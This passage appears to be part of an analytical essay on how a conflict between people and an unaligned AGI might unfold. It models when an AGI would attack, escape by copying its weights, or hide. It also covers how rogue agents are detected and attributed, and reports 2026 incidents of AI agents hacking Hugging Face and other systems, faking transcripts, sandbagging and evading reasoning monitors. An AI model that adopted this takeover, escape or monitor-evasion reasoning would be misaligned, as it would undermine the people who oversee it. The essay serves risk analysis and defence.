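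Their story also contains a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Sable cannot safely improve itself at first, because further training would change its goals and it is not yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It faces the same problem its developers faced. An unaligned AGI that wanted to keep its goals might therefore hold back from rapid self-improvement and spend longer in the middle range. But its developers would not hesitate to train a successor, which could give the AGI a reason to hurry.

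### When attacking early makes sense

Suppose an AGI can either attack now, with chance *p* of winning, or wait until its chance has risen to *P*. If it waits, there is a risk *d* that its developers retrain or replace it first. It does better to attack now if

*p* > (1 − *d*) × *P*

An AGI might have a 10 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now and a 90 per cent chance if it survives to attack later. If the risk of being replaced while it waits is 50 per cent, waiting gives it a 45 per cent chance of winning, so it should wait. If the risk is 95 per cent, waiting gives it only a 4.5 per cent chance, so attacking now is better. The two choices are equal when the risk is about 89 per cent.

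For an AGI that needs eight months to reach its later strength, a total risk of 89 per cent is equivalent to about 24 per cent a month. If it needs only two weeks, the same total risk is equivalent to about 67 per cent a week. A fast takeoff therefore makes a winnable battle less likely, because it both shortens the middle range and gives an AGI less reason to attack during it.

The calculation assumes that replacement is as bad for the AGI as defeat. If the AGI expects its successor to share some of its goals, as in Bostrom's example, replacement would be better than defeat. Even at a 95 per cent risk of replacement, the AGI should wait if it thinks being replaced is worth at least 6 per cent as much as winning. A failed attack might also lead developers to train later systems more carefully, which would give the AGI another reason to wait.

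An AGI that expects to be replaced can also try to escape instead of fighting. Suppose that successfully copying its weights to outside servers would reduce its risk of replacement from 95 to 50 per cent, and so raise its chance of eventually winning to 45 per cent. Even if a failed escape meant certain defeat, trying to escape would be better than an attack with a 10 per cent chance of success, as long as the escape had at least a 23 per cent chance of working. The threat of replacement might therefore cause more escapes than battles.

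Fear of people in general could have a similar effect to fear of replacement. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that most writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AGI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. Such an AGI might attack even if it wanted nothing that people own. It would still have to consider whether attacking would make it safer, since a failed attack would turn a possible threat into a certain one.

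Rival AIs can also raise *d*. If another company is about to build an AGI with different goals, an AGI that waits might lose to that system, even if people never suspect anything. An AGI in this position might do better to cooperate with its rival against people, or to sabotage it quietly, as Sable does. But those options require time and access, and an AGI that lacked both might gamble on an early attack.

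The AGI could also misjudge its chances. Suppose waiting would give it a 45 per cent chance of winning. If its real chance now is 10 per cent but it believes the chance is 60 per cent, it will attack now. This could easily happen, because no AGI has ever fought humanity. An AGI could just as easily underestimate its chances and wait too long, but then people wouldn't observe a battle.

Poor planning is a weaker reason to expect a war, because short-sighted systems seem more likely to cause isolated incidents than a battle for control of the world. A system that cares mainly about finishing its current task might expose itself by breaking rules or attacking a server in its way. But it would have little reason to attempt a takeover, because most of the benefits of ruling the world lie in the future.

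If many AIs want to overthrow people but cannot coordinate, the most impatient one decides when the fighting starts. If each of 20 such systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking too soon, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would do so. The figure would be much lower for copies of one model, because they would tend to make the same decision. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot act together. He suggests developing AIs with very different designs so that they struggle to coordinate.

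A badly overconfident AGI, or one that attacked alone when it needed allies, would probably be easy to beat. An AGI that faced almost certain replacement might be better prepared and so harder to beat, but still choose to fight at poor odds. In every case, something has to go wrong for the AGI before it fights a battle it would probably lose. This is plausible, especially if companies build many AGIs, but people most need to catch the systems that avoid these mistakes.

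### Wars that neither side wants

An AGI and its opponents might also fight because they cannot agree on a peace that both would prefer. Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model of war. It starts from the fact that war destroys things, so the two sides would have more to divide between them if they made a deal.

Suppose an AGI has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in dispute. The AGI can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of the original resources from fighting, and people can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent. A deal would save the 20 per cent that war would destroy, so both sides would do better with any deal that gave the AGI between 24 and 44 per cent. In general, if the AGI's chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a share *c*, both sides do better with a deal that gives the AGI between *p*(1 − *c*) and *p*(1 − *c*)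 + *c*.

This range always exists when the two sides agree on the odds and trust each other. But the model treats a 30 per cent chance of getting everything as equal to a guaranteed 30 per cent share. People who feared extinction might accept worse terms to avoid the gamble.

Disagreement about the odds can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources and the winner would take the rest. The AGI believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, but people think it has only a 10 per cent chance. The AGI expects to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of the original resources by fighting, so it will demand at least that much. People expect to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent, so they will offer no more than 28 per cent. At this level of destruction, a deal becomes impossible once the AGI's estimate of its own chances is more than 25 percentage points above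 the human one. If war would destroy half the resources, no disagreement would be large enough to rule out a deal.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements about each side's chance of winning. An AGI would probably fight with unfamiliar methods, and people cannot read its plans from its weights. Some leaders might not believe an AI could be a real opponent, and would estimate their own chance of victory at 100 per cent. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. States at war, by contrast, usually know roughly what weapons the other side has and may have fought each other before.

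An unaligned AGI that nobody has detected faces another problem. To negotiate, it has to reveal that its goals conflict with people's, and its developers can then retrain it. Demonstrating its strength would get it better terms but might teach people how to defeat it. Unless people had made a believable promise not to punish an AGI for coming forward, hiding would usually be safer for it.

Even if both sides know the odds exactly, they may not be able to trust each other's promises. Suppose the AGI's chance of winning a war will rise from 30 to 90 per cent, and that a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and leave the rest to the winner. After the shift, the AGI could expect 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8) from a war, so people could hope to keep at most 28 per cent in a deal. If they fight now, they can expect 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). When the period after the shift is long enough to matter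 much more than the present, people do better to fight now. The AGI could avoid this by promising never to demand more than 44 per cent, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

Political scientists call such an attack a preventive war. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. The same reasoning would lead people to attack an AGI in the middle range, and the AGI might attack first because it expected this. So a winnable battle is more likely under the bargaining model than under the argument about waiting, as long as people know that the AGI exists and is growing.

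Some of the most obvious compromises between people and an AGI would change which side would win a conflict. People would want to keep an off-switch, but an AGI that agreed to one would give up its main way to enforce the rest of the deal. The AGI would want permission to improve itself, and even limited permission would make it stronger in the next negotiation. Goldstein thinks disputes like these are unusually hard to settle.

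A war might also be hard to limit. Human opponents sometimes hold back from bombing cities because they have their own to protect. An AGI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side receives 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it receives nothing and the other receives 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. People and an AGI with no shared history might not reach that level of trust, so even a battle that people won could be extremely destructive.

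Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property rights or a place in democratic politics so that they have something to lose by fighting. Limits on growth would help most here, because they would make promises easier to trust and lengthen the middle range. Rights and property would also give an AGI resources, so they would be risky without some limit on its growth.

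### Trade and avoidance

Some people doubt that a misaligned AGI would want to fight at all. Having different goals from someone is not usually a good reason to kill them. Companies with opposing interests sign contracts, and people leave most jellyfish alone because swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating them. An AGI could sell its work to people, or find energy and materials where nobody would object. Greater ability would make it easier for an AGI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them.

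This is a good argument about an AGI that still depends on people for electricity and chips, since a war would put both at risk. Such an AGI could also communicate and make agreements, which jellyfish cannot. An AGI with modest aims might be able to get nearly everything it wanted legally.

An AGI's bargaining position improves as it grows. *Treacherous Turn*, an article on the forum LessWrong, says that an agent prefers mutually beneficial trade until it can take what it wants by force and so get more than it would by trading. In the bargaining model, an AGI with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of the resources could expect to get about 98 per cent of them by fighting, so the best deal people could hope for would leave them with about 2 per cent.

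Two per cent of the world's resources might be enough for people to live on, and an AGI might leave them more if it cared about them even slightly. But an indifferent AGI could kill people without deciding to attack them. According to SuperSummary, the superintelligence at the end of the Sable story lets the oceans boil because it needs to cool its fusion reactors. People could not offer their labour in exchange for survival, because by then Sable's robots do all the work it once needed people for.

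If an AGI trades with people, there is no battle in which they could defeat it and no obvious reason for them to start one, while the AGI uses its earnings to grow. During this period, an AGI waiting for the right moment to attack would behave the same way as a sincere trading partner. People would have to tell which one they were dealing with while they were still strong enough to act.

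## Noticing the attack and knowing what is behind it

To stop an AGI while it is still weak, people have to notice that something is wrong (detection) and find out who or what is behind it (attribution). With an unaligned AGI, this means answering four questions:

1. Is something wrong?
2. Is an AI doing it?
3. Is a person directing the AI?
4. How far has it got?

People usually notice an attack first and then work out what is behind it, so the delays add up while the AGI grows. In 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) got into an Australian government website. According to the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), 83 days passed before anyone told the government. An AGI whose strength doubled every four months would become about 60 per cent stronger in that time. If its strength doubled every week, it would become about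 3,700 times as strong.

### Seeing that something is wrong

Detection needs a record of events and somebody who can tell the suspicious ones from the ordinary ones, and it fails most simply when nobody looks. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs of its Claude models and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

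Looking at everything would produce mostly false alarms, because odd events are common and hostile ones are rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A monitor that caught all six, but also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless runs, would raise about 1,410 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real, and staff who see that many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously.

The signs may also be scattered across many organisations. A strange login at a bank, an unpaid bill at a cloud company and a burst of traffic at a university would go to three security teams, and each might sensibly treat the sign it saw as minor. An AGI that spread out its preparations in this way would be harder to notice, even if it made little effort to hide.

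### Tracing it to an AI

A company that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether it is a criminal, a spy or an AI agent. Fast, round-the-clock activity can suggest an AI agent, but human hackers also leave programs running overnight. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts about how to detect AI systems outside human control. It rates activity at an inhuman pace as weak evidence because it is easy to mimic.

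Their experts had more confidence in two other signs: doing far more than a task requires, and using great skill for a trivial purpose. The second fits the best-known case of 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, which spies and criminals prize, to try to cheat on a test. But an AGI attempting a takeover would have a purpose that matched its skill, so it might not show this sign.

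An AI can also pass for several people. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. In the most serious case in its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but had no easy way to know that one AI system was behind all the identities.

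The best evidence is usually the log kept by whoever runs the agent, which can include its instructions, reasoning and actions. The victim does not have this log, and the company that keeps it may not know about the attack, so somebody has to match the attack to the log. If an AGI had copied its weights to machines that its developer did not run, the developer would have no log of what it did there.

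### Finding out whether a person is in charge

An AI agent following a criminal's or spy's orders may leave the same traces on a victim's servers as one acting against its operator's wishes. Investigators can tell the two apart if they have the agent's instructions. Without those, they have to show that no human operator exists, which is much harder than finding one.

Even full records may show that people ordered only part of what the AI did. OpenAI's staff had told their agents to break into practice targets, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents also gave each other orders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work passed down from a single coordinating agent. The three investigators came from METR, which tests AI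 systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a case like this, someone tracing the orders would find another AI giving them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An outsider who intercepted only those messages could easily have thought they came from a human commander.

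If a government blamed a rival state for an AGI's attack, it might retaliate against that state and leave the AGI alone. An AGI that understood this could plant evidence implicating the rival. Governments could also mistake a state's attack for an AGI's, because a state caught hacking its neighbours would have a reason to blame a rogue AI.

### Judging how far it has got

To defeat an AGI, people need to know where its copies are running, which passwords it has stolen, and what money and helpers it has. They could find ten hidden copies and still not know whether there are more.

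A partial solution from statistics is to have two teams search independently and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 copies, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's copies, so it probably found about half of all copies, which puts the total at around 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still missing. The method assumes every copy is equally easy to find. If an AGI had hidden a few copies especially well, both teams would miss them, and the overlap would make the search look more complete than it was.

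An estimate can also go out of date while people are making it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says the agents went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several server clusters in under 13 hours. The findings of a day-long investigation would have been out of date by the time it finished.

### Four incidents from 2026

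In each of these incidents, AI agents did things on the internet that nobody had authorised. Most of the dates come from the organisations that ran the agents. The dates for the Medicare portal, a statistics website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from Information Age.

| Incident | Agents acted | Noticed | Source known | Others told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | public: 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
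| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | by 12 August (OpenAI) | by 12 August | government: 10 September; public: by 24 September |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | 28 July | public: 4 August |
| Anthropic's tests | from April | 23 July | 24 July | victims: from 27 July; public: 30 July |

OpenAI was slower in the Hugging Face case than the table suggests, because the trouble had started two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and such notes grew into a message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

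The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had internet access and a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did both. Some staff had seen the message board, but the company says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the crash.

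Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says Hugging Face had detected an AI agent, so Hugging Face's staff apparently knew the attacker was an AI before anyone knew whose it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

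OpenAI discovered the agents through an alert about unusual activity inside its own network on 19 July, not through the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and created an administrator account. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Once OpenAI started looking, it took about a day to trace the break-in to its agents, but this depended on a lucky alert and on both companies having kept good records.

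Understanding the agents' purpose took longer. OpenAI first said the agents wanted the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run of the model family involved was shut down, but they later found another version still in use and stopped it on 29 July. The version they missed did no known harm, but a missed copy of an AGI might restart the conflict.

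AISI was much faster. Its monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes and, within an hour, had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test live, and the alert came only because an agent had sent data through a network commonly used to hide where traffic comes from. An agent that had not used that network might have gone unnoticed for longer. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates the public announcement to 4 August.

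AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of them. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Anthropic might not have found its three incidents if OpenAI had not made its disclosure. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records all along, but the company did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had identified all three incidents by the following day, at least 85 days after the first of them.

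One of Anthropic's incidents shows that people can sometimes contain an attack without knowing who is behind it. A Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour without needing to know that an AI had written it. In that time, 15 computers ran the package, including one at a security company whose systems the model then entered.

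The Medicare case had the longest delay between discovery and disclosure. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had reached public and non-public files. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September, at least 29 days later, and officials read the email the next day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

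By the time of that hearing in October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents. It was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases, which Eurasia Review described in *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach protected data. Anthropic said these cases had little real-world impact, but several happened in ordinary use rather than in tests.

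### Clumsy agents and careful ones

These events can be read hopefully. People eventually found the agents and stopped them, and none of the agents was attempting a takeover. Most of the monitoring was poor, so it could be improved a lot. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. One company's disclosure led another to check its records within days. Anthropic's newest model stopped its own attack after concluding that its target was real, although Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

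If an AGI were as careless as these agents, people would have a good chance of catching it early. But nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed, so nobody can work out what share people catch. Anthropic knew of no such break-ins on 22 July. By 24 July it knew of three, only because it had looked for them.

The agents also had little reason to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked. Agents had learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not a human reader. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If OpenAI took almost two months to understand what such agents were doing, it would probably take longer to understand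 a system that was trying to deceive its staff.

On the other hand, gathering the money, hardware and helpers for a takeover would leave many more traces than cheating on a test. The incidents don't show whether those extra traces would outweigh the AGI's extra care. They are better evidence about how people investigate than about how an AGI would behave. The investigators had ordinary weaknesses that companies can fix, such as not reading logs and not passing on what colleagues had seen.

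OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it "might be the last one we get". If developers train models not to do the things that gave these agents away, the models may behave better or may just misbehave less visibly, and people would see fewer incidents either way.

### Why tests and readable reasoning may reveal less

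Much of what people know about these incidents comes from the agents' own words. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it. The OpenAI agents were frank. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider the goal anyway. OpenAI later searched the reasoning it already had from training and found a warning sign, which was that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during one training run.

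Several things could make this text less useful. If developers punish a model for writing down bad plans, it may learn to carry them out without writing them down. More capable models may also need fewer written steps for the same task, or do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. A model that knows people read its reasoning might tailor it to them. Wijk and colleagues found that the Hugging Face agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be logged. This helped the investigators, but a more capable system might alter its reasoning too.

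The effect on detection could be gradual at first. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad plans that a model writes down. If the model writes down 95 per cent of its bad plans, the monitor has about an 86 per cent chance of catching any one plan. If the model writes down only half, that chance falls to 45 per cent. Over five attempts, the monitor would still have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, provided the attempts were independent. But if the model never writes its plans down, the monitor catches none of them, however many attempts the model makes.

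Tests have a related weakness. A patient AI like Bostrom's would behave well whenever it recognised a test, and better models should be better at recognising them. The errors in 2026 instead involved mistaking the real world for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its computers gave the year as 2026. AISI still can't say exactly when its agents understood that their actions were affecting real people. Investigators cannot easily tell a dangerous goal from a mistake when they don't know what a model believed.

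Developers could make tests more realistic, so that a model cannot tell them from ordinary use. But the most realistic tests include a real internet connection, which is how AISI's agents came to contact real people. AISI now plans to restrict such access and monitor its tests as they run, while trying to keep them realistic. An earlier AISI report, from May 2026, drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that today's oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes, according to Eurasia Review.

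### Watching from outside the laboratories

AI companies can't easily watch an AGI that has left their machines, and they may be slow to report one that hasn't. Bollinger and colleagues therefore propose an international monitoring body, independent of the companies, that would rely mainly on open-source intelligence. This means collecting and analysing information open to anyone, such as public records, website registrations and social media posts. Journalists and arms-control researchers already use it to investigate uncooperative governments.

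They consider two kinds of threat. One is an agent that escapes and gathers resources for itself. The other is an agent that an institution has deployed for ordinary work and that goes beyond what its operators intended. As an example of the second, they cite a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. They think monitors should concentrate on this kind for now, since it requires no new abilities. The escaped agent matters more, though, for the question of a battle with an AGI.

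The paper lists 12 traces that monitors could look for and rates each one. Six of them show the range:

| Trace | How feasible to monitor | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, shared by users, in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | high | high |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the task needs | high | high |
| Internet traffic to the companies that run advanced models | medium | high |
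| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | medium | high |
| Unexpected connections, or copies spreading across servers | low (high with a regulator's access) | high |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | medium | low |

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects conversations with AI systems that users have published and searches them for signs of scheming or deception. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it has documented hundreds of incidents. This can reveal bad behaviour in widely used models, possibly before their developers admit to it. But it can only find behaviour that a user saw and thought worth sharing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were talking to each other on a company's internal systems, where no member of the public could have seen and shared their conversations.

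The proposal about internet traffic is more relevant to an escaped AGI. The most capable models need expensive servers, and a small number of cloud companies own most of them. An agent that relies on such a model has to send requests to these servers whenever it reasons, so a computer that contacted them without an obvious reason would deserve a closer look. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable structural detection point now available. It would work poorly against an AGI that had its own weights and chips, like Sable with its 2,000 hidden chips, because it would not need to contact anyone else's model. Monitors would then have to look for the chips through sales records or electricity use.

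The main difficulty is access to data. Bollinger and colleagues say monitors could use their priority methods without help from AI laboratories or intelligence services, but their ratings of those methods are less optimistic. Spotting a spreading AI is the most useful of the methods for catching an AGI, and they rate its feasibility as low unless regulators can see private data. Cloud companies hold much of the relevant information, but they are not the organisations currently looking for rogue AI. The researchers accept that monitors using open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed case.

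The four incidents, which all became public after the paper came out, suggest that public traces can help reveal an attack. AISI's agents proposed malicious code on a public website and left messages there for other agents, and Claude's package was on a public registry. A good monitor might have noticed something odd in both places, but probably not that an AI was responsible. For the Medicare breach, the useful evidence seems to have been in private logs, so public monitoring would have done little.

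Outsiders learn more when companies give them access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face attack that a full investigation of such an incident should include finding out which models took part, whether they tried to deceive people, whether copies colluded, and whether training had caused the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Even weeks might be too long against a fast-growing AGI, but METR also suggests shorter inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

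People may therefore have to decide what to do before they have answered all four questions. Eurasia Review's article on military AI proposes that if the evidence that people control a system is missing or unreliable, the operator should reduce the system's permissions until it can show that they are justified. This rule is sensible for a single agent with a known operator and a tested substitute. It would be much harder to follow if the suspect system might be running in any of a thousand data centres and the only precaution was to switch off computers that hospitals and banks depend on.

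## Whether governments and companies would agree to fight

A developer or government could know that an AGI is unaligned and still do nothing to stop it. While the AGI runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can switch it off without outside help. Once it has spread to other companies' servers, or does work that hospitals and banks rely on, a government would probably have to order the shutdown.

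### Reasons to hold back

Leaders don't have to be sure that an AI system is dangerous for stopping it to make sense. On a simple calculation, it is worth stopping if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the system really is unaligned and heading for a disaster, *s* is the chance that stopping it would prevent the disaster, *L* is the loss from the disaster and *C* is the cost of stopping it. If a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, and a national shutdown would cost $2 trillion and have an even chance of working, the shutdown is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 4 per cent. The figures are invented, but with losses this large, even a fairly weak suspicion can justify an expensive response.

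A company would get a different answer because it pays for stopping its model but bears only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose a pause would cost it $50 billion and have the same even chance of working. For the world, the pause is worthwhile if *q* is above 0.1 per cent. But shareholders in a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so for them it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 10 per cent. The company's managers may care about more than its share price, and they too would suffer from the disaster. They would still be under pressure to wait for better evidence before pausing.

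Officials would similarly risk blame for ordering a shutdown. Everyone would see the damage from an unnecessary one, and even a necessary one might look like a mistake afterwards, because the disaster it prevented would never happen. Stix and colleagues warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, people may raise the alarm over smaller failures and make others sceptical of the concept. If only one warning in 20 were real, a government that acted on all of them would order 19 unnecessary shutdowns for every justified one. It would probably start ignoring warnings, as security staff do when they see too many false alarms.

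Leaders who take the danger seriously may still build an AGI because they fear a rival. Suppose two countries are each building one, and each project has an independent 30 per cent chance of ending in a takeover. If both carry on, the chance of at least one takeover is 51 per cent. If one country stops, that chance falls to 30 per cent, but there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will control an AGI while it has none. If its leaders see no loss in a race that ends without a takeover, they will prefer to carry on whenever they think a rival's victory would be more than 30 per cent as bad as a takeover. Both countries would be safer if both stopped, but neither can bring that about alone.

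Some people would also oppose a shutdown because they like the AI or make money from it. A capable AGI could have millions of satisfied customers by the time anyone suspected it, as well as employees and investors whose savings depended on it. Many of them would believe the accusation was wrong. They could help the AGI without fighting for it, since a court case or a few worried legislators might delay a shutdown by weeks.

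### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people with government experience handled such a decision in an exercise. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

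In the first half, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second half, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

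Before the players knew who was responsible, they favoured responses that could not be combined:

| Suspected attacker | What the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

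If the United States wrongly blamed China and mobilised against it while a rogue AI was spreading, it would lose time and antagonise the country whose help it most needed. The players looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as strengthening defences around infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

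In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they said the US government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the equipment they wanted to switch off, and some of the robots might be imported, so the government would also need help from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, an idea that raised worries about security and civil rights in two of the runs.

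In every run, the players wanted to attack the rogue AI once they knew they were facing one. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how best to do any of it. Many thought an effective response might already be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down infected systems, and said the United States had neither written one nor built the means to carry it out.

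At least some players in every run also wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the attack, since they expected to need AI for their defence. This is sensible, but it would give the government a reason to keep running systems similar to the ones that had just attacked it. Players in two runs disagreed about involving civilians. Some thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

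The exercise is some evidence that officials would agree to fight, since nobody had to persuade the players that a rogue AI was worth attacking. But the scenario made that decision unusually easy by including deaths on American soil and firmly identifying the culprit within a week. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, a reliable account of the agents' aims took weeks to appear. Officials with less evidence might have spent the second half of the exercise still arguing about China.

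The exercise was also small, with 50 players across four runs. Of these, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, and in one run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. All four runs used essentially the same scenario. Everyone played an American official, so nobody represented China or the companies that would have to switch off their own products. RAND did not model how strong the AI was or how it would react, so the results cannot show whether any of the players' plans would have worked. The results are better evidence of what officials would ask for in the first few hours.

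### A committee that votes both ways

The evidence might also stay ambiguous until it is too late to act. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds early signs that its AI is unaligned but cannot prove it.

By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to design a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. It doesn't try to escape, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility as long as it appears trustworthy. But when researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some safety research, as if the model had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that look for topics in its internal calculations also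 signal that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The managers hesitate because both of the team's detection methods can produce false alarms and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company managers.

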